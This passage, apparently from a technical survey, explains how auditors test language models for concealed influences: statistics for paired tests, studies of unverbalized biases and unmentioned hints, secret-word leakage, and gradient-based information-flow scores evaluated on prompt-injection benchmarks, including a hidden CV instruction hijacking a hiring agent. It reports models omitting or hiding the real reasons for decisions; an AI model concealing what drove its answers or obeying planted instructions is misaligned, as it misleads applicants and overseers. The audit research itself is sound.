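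The stated rule does not permit the note to matter, so the auditor only has to check whether the letters reveal that it does. If none of the 90 letters written with the note gives the relationship with the sister company as a reason, the auditor can report a concealed influence. This conclusion applies only to this applicant's file, and each other applicant's file would form another pair to test.

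Testing more pairs or more factors increases the risk of a false alarm. An auditor who tests 20 harmless factors at the 5 percent level has a 64 percent chance of at least one significant result if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of tests, so a factor here counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0025.

Checking the results after every run and stopping at the first significant one also produces too many false alarms. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) uses sequential tests, which control the error rate even when an auditor stops early. It also tests whether a difference exceeds a tolerance rather than whether it is exactly zero.

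### How many runs an audit needs

The number of runs depends mainly on the size of the effect. To detect a difference between approval probabilities p and q, the approximate number of runs of each version is

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent *power*, meaning an 80 percent chance of a significant result if the effect is real. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.46/0.04, or about 90 runs of each version, for 0.7 and 0.5, and about 4,350 for 0.53 and 0.50. The second difference is less than a sixth of the first and takes about 48 times as many runs to detect, because the number of runs grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference.

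These figures are for detecting any difference. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that the 20-point effect exceeds a 5-point tolerance, an auditor needs about 130 runs of each version. Testing 20 factors with the Bonferroni correction raises the number of runs needed to detect the 20-point effect from 90 to about 170 of each version.

### When the test finds nothing

If a lender runs each version of the file 90 times and finds no significant difference, it cannot conclude that the note has no influence. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* explains that a non-significant result can mean that there is no effect, or that the effect is real but hard to detect with the data available. If the true approval probabilities were 0.53 and 0.50, the test would give a significant result only about 7 percent of the time. Even if both versions got exactly 45 approvals, the 90 percent confidence interval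 for the difference would run from −12 to +12 points, so the data would be compatible with a substantial effect in either direction.

An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the effect is at least as large as the tolerance, and requires evidence to reject it. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual procedure, which uses two one-sided tests. For the loan model, the auditor tests the hypothesis that the note raises the approval rate by 5 points or more, and the hypothesis that it lowers the rate by 5 points or more. If the auditor can reject both at the 5 percent level, they can conclude that the effect is within the tolerance. This is the same as requiring the whole 90 percent confidence interval to lie between −5 and +5 points.

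The same interval therefore leads to one of three conclusions:

| 90 percent confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely above +5 points or entirely below −5 | The influence exceeds the tolerance |
| Entirely between −5 and +5 points | Any influence is within the tolerance |
| Includes +5 or −5 points | The test is inconclusive |

Equivalence tests check whether an effect is smaller than a chosen limit, not whether it is exactly zero. To show that an effect is exactly zero, Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends other methods, such as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit different hypotheses. A limit is more useful for a language model because an effect of exactly zero is so unlikely.

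Setting such a limit takes many more runs than detecting a large effect. For 80 percent power when both approval probabilities are 0.5, the formula in Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, which were designed for clinical trials, gives 1,713 runs of each version for a 5-point tolerance and about 42,800 for a 1-point tolerance. The number also rises if the note has a small but acceptable effect. Showing that a 3-point effect is below 5 points takes about 7,700 runs of each version.

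A lender could avoid this burden by choosing a generous tolerance after seeing the results. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found that none came with a numerical tolerance set in advance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids choosing a tolerance by reporting the smallest one the data would support. With 45 approvals out of 90 for each version, this would be about 12 percentage points. Readers can then decide whether that tolerance is small enough.

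An equivalence test on an average can also miss opposite effects on individual files that cancel out. Singh compared two compressed versions of a language model on 1,000 math problems. Their accuracy differed by 0.58 percentage points, but 9.1 percent of answers changed from right to wrong and 8.5 percent from wrong to right. An auditor therefore has to state whether the tolerance applies to the average or to each file.

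Singh calculates that it would take 2,730 problems to show that the two versions' accuracies are within 2 points of each other. This figure is probably too low for the 80 percent power Singh intends. The formula allows each of the two one-sided tests a 20 percent chance of failure, but both tests have to succeed, which happens only about 60 percent of the time if the true difference is zero. Allowing each test a 10 percent chance of failure, as in the clinical-trial formula, raises the requirement to about 3,780 problems.

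### Rare influences

Some influences have a large effect on very few files. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 of a lender's files at random, runs each with and without the note on a deterministic system, and finds that the decision never changes. If the note affected 1 file in 1,000, the probability of missing every affected file would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The test therefore only just rules out a rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence. A lender that handles 100,000 applications a year could still be deciding nearly 100 of them differently because of the note.

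If an event does not occur in n independent trials, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to 5 percent. Lowering the limit to 1 in a million would take 3 million files.

This limit applies only to files like those in the sample. If the model denies every application that contains a certain hidden phrase, and none of the lender's current files contain it, testing even 3 million of them would not reveal the problem. Someone who knows the phrase could later cause a denial by adding it to an application.

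## Experiments on factors that language models do not mention

An outside test can only check factors that someone has thought to vary. Arcuschin and colleagues had language models propose the factors and write the test files. Other researchers plant a factor, such as a hint or a secret word, and look for traces of it in what the model writes.

### An automated search

Arcuschin and colleagues compare the model's decisions on two versions of every file. Let b be the number of files the model approves only in the version that promotes the factor, and c the number it approves only in the version that plays it down. The factor counts as an unverbalized bias if

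1. b and c differ by more than chance would explain, according to McNemar's test, and
2. the model cites the factor as a reason in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision flipped.

McNemar's test ignores files that get the same decision twice. If the factor makes no difference, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, so b and c should be about equal. For large samples, the test statistic is

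z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a value beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5 percent level. The effect size is (b − c)/n, where n is the number of files. In the running example, 1,000 pairs with independent draws would give about 350 approvals only with the note and 150 only without it. That is an effect of 20 percentage points, with z = 8.9.

The search has four steps:

1. Software sorts the files into ten groups by similarity and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 files, but none of the tested model's answers, and proposes factors that might sway a decision.
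2. GPT-4.1-mini writes the two versions of each file. GPT-5.2 then rates a sample of pairs for each factor, and the factor is out if fewer than 75 percent of them change the factor cleanly. This removed 235 of 556 factors.
3. The tested model decides the original files. Any factor it cites in more than 30 percent of its answers is out, because the model already discloses it.
4. The tested model decides the paired files in stages, starting with 200 pairs and doubling. After each stage, the software drops factors that the model cites too often or that have almost no chance of becoming significant.

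Each search tested dozens of factors, so a Bonferroni correction lowered the significance threshold for a single factor to between 0.0003 and 0.0016. The researchers also made the threshold much stricter in the early stages to allow for repeated looks at the data.

They searched seven models from 2025 on three tasks: choosing job candidates to interview, approving loans and admitting students. This took about 2.3 million responses to paired files and cost $5,043. They found 52 effects, with an average size of 3.4 percentage points and a range of 1.5 to 6.0. Every gender effect favored women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favored the minority group. Some of the factors were less familiar:

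| Model and task | Version favored | Effect (points) | Cited when the decision flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Formal tone | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, loans | Flawless English | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Female applicant | 4.3 | 10.9% |
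| QwQ-32B, hiring | Fluent Spanish | 4.0 | 11.8% |

The two loan files about religion, described earlier, belong to the second row. The p-value for the whole set of files was below one in a million. In another pair of files, the applicant was a janitor with an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged possible fraud and rejected him when he was listed as Caucasian, but described the income as strong and approved him when he was listed as African American.

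The 95 percent confidence intervals for a third of the 52 effects include zero, even though these effects passed strict tests. This is probably because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method for two separate samples, which ignores the pairing and makes the intervals too wide.

### Net shifts and single responses

Unlike noninterference, McNemar's test measures only a net shift, so it misses effects that cancel out across files. Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the loan search five times on one model and never found the same factor having effects in opposite directions. This supports the effects they report, but a factor whose effects cancel out would not appear in any of the five searches. Their hiring files all concern one software engineering job, and they suggest varying the occupation to see whether the preference for women changes direction.

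Sampling noise can also flip a decision, because the tested model answers each version only once, at a temperature of 0.7. McNemar's test allows for this, because chance flips go both ways about equally often. But no single pair, including the two files about religion, can show that the factor changed that applicant's decision.

The noise also affects the count of mentions. For the ethnicity effect, the reported p-value and 1,490 pairs imply about 150 flips, roughly 120 in favor of the minority applicant and 30 against. The net shift is about 90 flips, or 60 percent of the total, so a model that cited ethnicity exactly when it made the difference would cite it in about 60 percent of flipped cases. The actual figure was 1.7 percent, which is too low for noise to explain.

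When a factor has a weak effect, a model could be counted as hiding the factor even if it disclosed the factor's influence every time. Between 5 and 20 percent of pairs flipped in these experiments. If 20 percent flip and the effect is 2 percentage points, the factor may account for only a tenth of the flips. The model's citation rate would then be 10 percent, well under the 30 percent limit. An auditor could check for this by rerunning unchanged files to see how often the decisions flip.

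Arcuschin and colleagues checked whether the results depend on GPT-4.1-mini's particular wording of the files. They generated the files for nine hiring factors three times each and ran Gemma 3 12B at temperature zero. No effect changed sign, and the typical spread was 0.64 percentage points.

In the same data, the search had flagged four of the nine factors, and their effects averaged 1.6 points. The effects of the five it had not flagged, such as education level and willingness to relocate, averaged 2.0 points. A factor's absence from the list of 52 is therefore weak evidence that it has no influence.

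### Who decides what counts as a mention

GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer cited the factor as a reason. To test its judgments, two of the researchers labeled 100 answers by hand. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). GPT-5-mini matched their consensus in 84 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.67. In most of its errors, it marked the factor as cited when the humans did not, so its errors are more likely to mask a real effect than to produce a false one.

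The 30 percent limit is arbitrary, but its exact value matters less because models tended to cite a factor either very often or hardly ever. Only 8 percent of the citation rates for flipped decisions were between 20 and 40 percent.

The researchers also planted biases in Gemma 3 27B by instructing it to approve or reject loans according to a factor, and either to conceal this or to say so. The search correctly excluded all 40 disclosed biases and found 34 of the 40 concealed ones, missing six because the judge mistook related words for a mention of the factor. But the instructions told the model to always approve or reject, so the test provides little evidence about effects of 3 points.

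Whether a model appears to have unverbalized biases can depend heavily on what counts as a mention. Grok 4.1 Fast showed none in admissions, because it had already cited 87 percent of the factors often enough for them to be excluded. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The judge was supposed to count such a denial as a mention, although it does not disclose an influence.

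### Factors that nobody tested

The search covers only factors that o3 generates, and o3 is unlikely to generate an arbitrary hidden phrase. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and let users add their own factors.

The check on file quality removed 65 percent of the hiring factors, including age. To make a candidate look older, GPT-4.1-mini added early jobs to the résumé, which also made the candidate look more experienced. The researchers were right to discard those files, but this left them with no finding on age, an obvious concern in hiring.

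Results from one task may not carry over to another. Flawless English raised loan approvals by a few points in three models, which rarely cited it. In a hiring test, flawless English had an effect of 21.5 points, but the model cited it in 79 percent of its answers.

### Planted hints and rates of admission

Researchers can plant a factor instead of having to find one. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check its reasoning for any mention of using the hint.

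Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The test used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, one of which only reordered the options. The other five produced 10,276 switches to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models mentioned the hint's influence in 69.7 percent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation.

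These rates are much higher than those in an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which found 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and suggests that more explicit hints, a different model version and a more generous judge could explain the gap.

The choice of judge certainly matters. Young also scored every case with a two-step method, which accepted any reasoning that matched phrases such as "professor said" and sent the rest to three other language models. It put the overall rate at 82.6 percent and ranked the hints differently:

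| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata includes this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

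The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. Models often repeated what the professor believed, which is enough to count as a phrase match. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, which is closer to a test of disclosure.

The measured rate of disclosure also depends on which text counts as the disclosed account. Young searched for keywords and found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the private reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A loan applicant would normally see only the final answer. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the admission, but the prompt asked them only to select an option, so some of the final answers may have been too short to explain anything.

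Young tested for influence by comparing one answer without the hint to one answer with it. Any added sentence can change a model's answer to a question that is difficult for it, and a model that switches at random to one of the three other options will choose the hinted one a third of the time. Some of the "unadmitted" influence may therefore be just sensitivity to wording. A neutral sentence of similar length would have been a useful control.

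### Hints that take work to use

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) found a far higher rate of admission. To rule out lucky guesses, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used math problems whose answers are whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. When the model then got the answer right with a clue in the prompt, it had almost certainly used the clue.

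METR also wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some stated the answer. Others hid it in a calculation or a brainteaser, so the model could not decode them without writing out the steps. In 21,272 runs with these harder clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly concealed both the steps and its use of a clue.

This result depends on a relaxed definition, under which reasoning counts as faithful if it either acknowledges the clue or shows every major step in decoding it. In one of METR's illustrations, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it saw the multiplication in a dream. This reasoning counts as faithful because it shows the steps, even though the model gives a false source for them. Under a strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

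METR wanted to find out whether a monitor can catch a model using a clue, and the reasoning steps may be enough for that. The monitor, another language model that saw the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and falsely flagged 3.8 percent of the others. It did nearly as well on easy clues. These results are probably due in part to the subject, because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a derivation, while a decision to approve a loan gives no similar sign.

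The note in the running example is also an easy clue, because a model can identify the applicant as a customer of the sister company without writing anything down. METR found that the professor, metadata and grader hints from the earlier research were all this simple. METR's high rate is therefore compatible with the lower rates in other studies, and the lower rates are more relevant to the loan case.

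Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85 percent of the time, so METR used an unusual prompt that made models rely on them. METR acknowledges that this prompt could also have made the models mention the clues more often. It also tried prompts designed to make models obscure their reasoning, and the results held up when the pressure to do so was modest.

### Does a missing mention make an explanation unfaithful?

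Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to counting mentions at all. They argue that any explanation must leave things out, so omitting a hint may make the reasoning incomplete rather than unfaithful. In their tests on three small models, at least 80 percent of the answers that switched to the hinted one came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. They then looked for signs that this reasoning still mattered.

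In one experiment, researchers took the reasoning a model had written with the hint, put it after the original question without the hint, and measured the probability of the hinted answer. For the professor hint, the probability rose in all three models on all three sets of questions. The hint had therefore acted partly through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentioned it and a reader could not tell that a hint had shaped the argument. This counts against the view that such reasoning is only a justification added afterwards.

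In another experiment, Zaman and Srivastava sampled up to 128 answers per question and estimated the probability that at least one of k answers mentioned the hint. When one of the models, Gemma 3 4B, was given the professor hint, this probability reached almost 90 percent with 16 answers. They take the increase as evidence that the model can report the hint but often leaves it out.

The figure is less favorable than it seems, since an applicant gets only one letter, not 16. If each answer mentions the hint with probability 0.13, the chance of at least one mention in 16 answers is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89 percent. The curve has to rise with k whenever the per-answer probability is above zero, so the rise alone does not show why the model omits the hint.

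Zaman and Srivastava's objection is sound as a point about faithfulness, which concerns whether the reasoning matches how the model reached its answer. Concealed influence is a narrower question about whether the reader learns of the factor. They themselves call the count of mentions "a useful reporting measure", and the applicant cares about whether the factor is reported.

Their judge agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time, but only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 percent of the real ones. If these figures come from the same sample, about 16 percent of the texts contained a mention, so a judge that always answered "no mention" would have agreed with the humans 84 percent of the time. When mentions are rare, the agreement rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a judge detects them. Arcuschin and colleagues avoided this problem by validating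 their judge on a roughly balanced sample.

### Secrets that leak without a mention

Models can also omit a factor because someone tells them to. Arcuschin and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo respond to political statements as a Republican. This raised its agreement rate by 19 percentage points, and it mentioned the role in 18 percent of cases. When they also told it to keep the role secret, it never mentioned the role, but the effect on agreement was 23 points.

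A text may reveal a factor that it does not mention. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one written with a given secret word. Random guessing would be right half the time. The 15 secret words gave 105 pairs of stories, and testing each pair with both words and in both orders gave 420 guesses per model.

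The secret word did not appear in any story, but the guesser was still right 64 to 79 percent of the time for five of the seven models. When the secret word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a slender stringed instrument and a bow.

Holtzman and West also tried a stronger instruction, to avoid any theme or image associated with the word. The guesser's accuracy then fell below 50 percent for every model, although DeepSeek's result was within the range of chance. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was told to hide "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives at over 90 miles an hour, so a guesser looking for patience will pick the other story.

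This is still information flow. If the stories had the same distribution whatever the secret was, no guesser could do better or worse than 50 percent on average, because each story is the right answer equally often. A guesser who is reliably wrong is as useful as one who is reliably right, since anyone who knows about the pattern can reverse the guesses. For a guesser with accuracy a, the guess carries at least

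1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) bits

about which story goes with the word. This formula gives the same value for a and 1 − a. It is zero at 50 percent and 1 bit at either 0 or 100 percent. Applied to the published accuracies, it gives:

| Model | Accuracy, "don't reveal" | Bits | Accuracy, "actively hide" | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 0.26 | 26.7% | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 0.24 | 25.0% | 0.19 |
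| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 0.23 | 47.5% | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 0.12 | 26.0% | 0.17 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 0.06 | 30.3% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 0.01 | 21.0% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 0.02 | 8.8% | 0.57 |

For four of the seven models, the instruction to hide the word *increased* the information in the guesses. The increase was largest for GPT-5.4, whose stories revealed almost nothing under the milder instruction. Under the stronger one, the reversed guesses would be right 91 percent of the time.

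Sonnet's stories show that avoiding a secret word can reveal it. Under the stronger instruction, at least 10 of its 15 stories were set in a lighthouse, but the one whose secret word was "lighthouse" was set in a hospital waiting room. Someone who read all 15 could work out which one was hiding that word.

Hiding did help against an observer trying to name the exact word. With up to 20 tries, a guesser succeeded in 45 of 210 cases under the milder instruction and 2 of 210 under the stronger one. As with g-leakage, the amount that leaks depends on the observer's goal.

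The p-values in this study are probably too small. Holtzman and West treat the 420 guesses as independent, but the guesses come from only 15 stories, so one revealing story affects many of them. But the main pattern reappeared with two other sets of words. On randomly chosen nouns, the four most accurate models in the table scored between 60 and 70 percent, and GPT-5.4 again scored below 50 percent.

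The amount leaked also depends on the kind of text. With short jokes, accuracy was close to 50 percent for every model, partly because the jokes hardly varied. Opus produced the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. Five-paragraph essays revealed little, except Llama's. A formulaic decision letter may therefore leak less than a story, but Holtzman and West did not test letters or secrets more complex than a single word.

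A secret may have influenced a text even if one reader's accuracy is near 50 percent, because another reader might do better. DeepSeek matched its own stories to the right words 77.6 percent of the time, while Opus matched the same stories correctly 86.7 percent of the time.

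## Estimating influence from inside the model

The experiments described so far compare the model's outputs without examining its internals. An auditor who has the model's weights can also use a single recorded run to estimate how sensitive the output was to each part of the prompt. Security researchers developed such estimates largely because the labels described earlier tend to spread to everything.

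### Labels that spread too far

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that, for now, software can only label a model's reply with the combined labels of all the model's inputs, as LLMbda does. Because an agent puts each reply into its next prompt, the labels accumulate until nearly every text carries every label. Costa and colleagues use this rule in their system and call it sound but possibly "overly conservative".

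Most of the labels are right at any single step. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined calls to language models in open-source programs and found that only 12 to 14 percent of the inputs left no visible trace in the output. The errors become a problem over repeated steps.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how sensitivity labels spread through teams of agents. An agent that had seen sensitive data kept the label from then on. With five agents and four sensitive steps in a 20-step task, the share of steps with a sensitive label was about 5 percentage points higher when all messages went through a central hub than when agents that needed each other's results were connected directly. Adding agents slowed the spread, but no arrangement stopped it.

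In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) consider noninterference too strict a goal for language-model agents because any token may weakly affect any later one. The theorem that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states supports this view.

The LLMbda paper replies that software can keep untrusted data in a separate, temporary conversation. Gregory and colleagues' simulation has no equivalent, because its agents never forget. But the answer from the separate conversation is still labeled, so the program may have to endorse it. If the answer is one of n fixed categories, as in Garby and colleagues' email example, an attacker's influence is at most log₂ n bits, or 3 bits for eight categories. Three of their 16 banking tasks require the agent to act on the contents of an untrusted file, which is impossible without endorsement.

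Costa and colleagues mention another approach, by Siddiqui and others, which identifies the messages that influenced a reply and then regenerates the reply from those messages alone. The new reply therefore needs only those messages' labels, but the choice of messages might still depend on the ones left out.

Isolation therefore works well for data that the decision does not need. It cannot help with the bank statement discussed earlier, which the model has to read to assess the applicant's debts. In that case, an auditor needs to measure how the model used each part of the statement.

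### From noise to bits

Štorek and colleagues call their measure *geometric information flow*, or GIF. It applies the idea of mutual information to random noise inside the model. For the note in a loan file, the definition works as follows:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with variance τ to every number in the embeddings of the note's tokens, and leave the rest of the prompt alone. Call the noise U.
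2. The model computes its next-token distribution from the noisy prompt and draws a token, Y.
3. The flow from the note to that token is I(U; Y), the amount the token reveals about the noise.

The flow is zero if the model doesn't use the note, because the noise then changes nothing, and high if small changes to the note's embeddings shift the distribution a lot.

Calculating I(U; Y) exactly would require averaging the model's output over all possible noise. Štorek and colleagues instead approximate the model near the original prompt, using three matrices:

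- J, the *Jacobian*, contains slopes. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final hidden state changes as one number in the note's embeddings changes.
- W converts the hidden state into a score for each token.
- F, the *softmax Fisher matrix*, describes how much a small change in the scores changes the distribution. If p is the list of token probabilities, F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, so its diagonal entries are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and the others are −pᵢpⱼ.

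Together they give

M = Jᵀ Wᵀ F W J

For a small noise vector u, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the noisy and original distributions is approximately ½uᵀMu. M therefore measures how much a small change to the note in any given direction affects the output.

The last step replaces the model with a simpler channel that has the same local behavior. Its output is AU + N, where AᵀA = M and N is standard Gaussian noise. Engineers have long had an exact formula for the mutual information of such a channel, and this is the GIF score:

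GIF = ½ log det(I + τM) = ½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ)

Here I is the identity matrix, and the eigenvalues λᵢ of M measure the output's sensitivity in each independent direction. Base-2 logarithms give the score in bits.

### One sensitive direction

Suppose the model answers "approve" or "deny" with probability 0.5 each, and only one direction in the note's embeddings matters. Moving one unit in that direction raises the score of "approve" by 2 relative to "deny". The single nonzero eigenvalue is then

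λ = p(1 − p) × 2² = 0.25 × 4 = 1

and the GIF score is ½ log₂(1 + τ). If the score difference changes in a straight line, we can also calculate the true flow I(U; Y) numerically:

| Noise variance τ | GIF score | True flow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0072 bits | 0.0071 bits |
| 1 | 0.50 bits | 0.33 bits |
| 15 | 2.0 bits | 0.76 bits |

The approximation is very accurate when the noise is tiny but poor when it is large. At τ = 15, it gives 2 bits for a decision that can carry at most 1, because the substitute channel outputs a list of real numbers instead of a token, so the score has no upper bound.

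The choice of τ can change which of two passages scores higher. Suppose one passage has a single sensitive direction with λ = 10, and another has five with λ = 1 each. The first scores higher at τ = 0.01 (0.069 bits against 0.036), but the second scores higher at τ = 10 (8.6 bits against 3.3).

### What the proof covers

Štorek and colleagues prove that the score is *locally sound*:

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ → 0

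The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The proof has three steps. First, the true flow compares each noisy distribution with their average, and comparing them with the original distribution instead can only increase the result. Second, averaging ½uᵀMu over the noise gives τ/2 times the trace of M (the sum of its eigenvalues). Third, this value differs from the GIF formula only by terms of order τ².

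Lean checked these results. They assume that the hidden state responds almost linearly near the original prompt, with an error of at most K times the squared size of the change, within some radius. The theorem does not supply K or the radius for any actual model, so it gives no guarantee at a particular τ. Štorek and colleagues state that the Lean proof does not verify any deployed model.

An example from Xu and colleagues shows how far the GIF score can fall below the true flow. The score of "approve" exceeds that of "deny" by 20u, where u is a number in the input that currently equals 1. The model approves with near certainty, but changing u to −1 makes it deny with near certainty. The only eigenvalue of M is about 0.0000008. At τ = 1, the GIF score is less than a millionth of a bit, while the true flow is almost 0.6 bits, since the noise reverses the decision about 16 percent of the time.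 Local soundness still holds, because sufficiently small noise would almost never reverse the decision.

The problem arises whenever a model is confident. Xu and colleagues prove that F shrinks towards zero as the top token's probability approaches 1, and the score shrinks with it if the slopes stay bounded. Lowering the temperature eventually has the same effect if there is a clear top token. The score then approaches zero even if the note determined which token came out on top.

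The software also only approximates the formula. Calculating M exactly would take thousands of passes through the model for every output token, so the software estimates its trace from a few random probes. The accuracy guarantee for this estimator, Hutch++, is an assumption in the Lean proof. Štorek and colleagues compared the estimates with exact values for 150 output tokens, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Even the setting that used the least compute ranked the input tokens in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.957. The estimated values were much less accurate, with a relative error of 63 percent at that setting and 36 percent at the one that used the most compute.

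### Where 82 bits come from

The main example in *GIF* is a hiring agent whose instructions require five years of professional experience with Python and machine learning. An applicant with two years of JavaScript experience hides a sentence in their CV telling the agent to recommend them anyway, at a salary of $200,000, and the agent does so. Štorek and colleagues report that 82 bits flow into the recommendation from the hidden instruction, 27 from the system prompt with the hiring criteria, and 16 from neutral text.

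A single token cannot carry 82 bits, because mutual information never exceeds the entropy of the output. For one token, that entropy is at most the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size, or 16.6 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. If 82 bits were the true flow, it would have to be a sum over at least five tokens. The recommendation is presumably longer than that, so such a sum is the natural explanation. But the substitute channel has no such cap, so a large τ could also produce 82 bits from fewer tokens. Štorek and colleagues do not report τ, the model or the rule for combining tokens in this example, so readers cannot determine from the figure how much information the CV contributed.

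Comparing scores between passages is more informative than looking at each score alone, though passage length affects the comparison. Adding tokens to a passage can only raise its score, because the noise is then applied to more tokens. A long, dull document could therefore score higher than a short note that decides the case.

The system prompt scored 27 bits, but it contains the hiring criteria, which are supposed to influence the decision. It would also score high for a perfectly behaved agent.

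### Tests on agents

Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on recorded runs of six open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families. They used AgentDojo, a similar benchmark called MSB, and AgentDAM, which checks whether web agents reveal private data unnecessarily.

For each action, the researchers took the input tokens with the highest scores and calculated the share that were planted instructions or private data. A useful measure should give a higher share in runs where the agent did something wrong. The table shows the probability that a measure based on the top ten tokens ranks such a run above a harmless one, averaged over the six models, where 0.5 is chance.

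| Method | AgentDojo | MSB | AgentDAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Effect on the chosen token's score only | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| RTBAS, based on attention | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

GIF clearly beat the attention-based method. Its advantage over the simpler gradient method in the second row is small, so most of its success comes from using gradients rather than from the information theory built on them. On a sample of runs, GIF also did better on average than GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, at about a ninth of the cost.

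The researchers acknowledge that these benchmarks don't record which tokens caused an action. Instead, the scoring rewards a method for pointing to the planted text when an attack succeeded. This is a reasonable proxy for influence when the planted text is an explicit command, but influence is harder to identify when a note subtly raises the chance that a loan is approved.

Two cases show the measure's appeal and its limits. In one, an agent sent an email to an attacker's address but with the wrong contents, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. GIF attributed 31 percent of the flow into the address to the planted instruction, which correctly identifies a partial success. In the other, an agent turned private notes into a public comment that included a neighbor's name but not the street address. GIF gave the street address a score of zero, which Štorek and colleagues describe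 as certifying zero flow. That claim is too strong, because in Xu and colleagues' example the score is almost zero even though the input decides the output.

### What a small stand-in model can detect

GIF needs access to a model's weights, which outside auditors rarely have. Štorek and colleagues therefore had the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model read AgentDojo runs produced by Qwen 3 32B and by GPT-OSS 120B, which is 200 times the small model's size. They used the small model's scores to select passages for another language model to judge. Using these scores instead of the original models' scores changed F1, which combines missed violations and false alarms, by at most 0.7 percentage points.

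This means the method needs little computation, but it also suggests that the scores depend mostly on the text and little on the particular model that acted on it. That suits planted commands, which most models process similarly. If a lender's model had learned an unusual preference for the sister company's customers, a stand-in without that preference would probably not reveal it.

### An independent comparison

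Xu and colleagues tested GIF against their own method, Sightline, on 2,842 calls to language models, from programs in 2,103 groups of related code repositories. Sightline uses *attention*, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between token positions. They prove that an input can have a first-order effect on the output only through attention to it. But a model may attend to text without using it, so Sightline learns from labeled examples which patterns of attention indicate use.

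The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was highly confident in one in five of its outputs, with all the alternative tokens together having an average probability below 1 percent. Among the most confident fifth of outputs, GIF ranked a used input above an unused one 63 to 75 percent of the time across four models, compared with 91 to 96 percent for Sightline. With each method's threshold set to miss about 1 percent of the used inputs, Sightline ruled out 44 to 66 percent of the unused ones, and GIF ruled out 1 to 12 percent.

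RTBAS also did better than GIF in most of these tests, the opposite of what Štorek and colleagues found. The two studies are not directly comparable, however, because Xu and colleagues trained RTBAS on their own labels and tested each method's verdicts on whole inputs to ordinary programs, including many short, confident answers. Štorek and colleagues tested whether the highest-ranked tokens included an attack.

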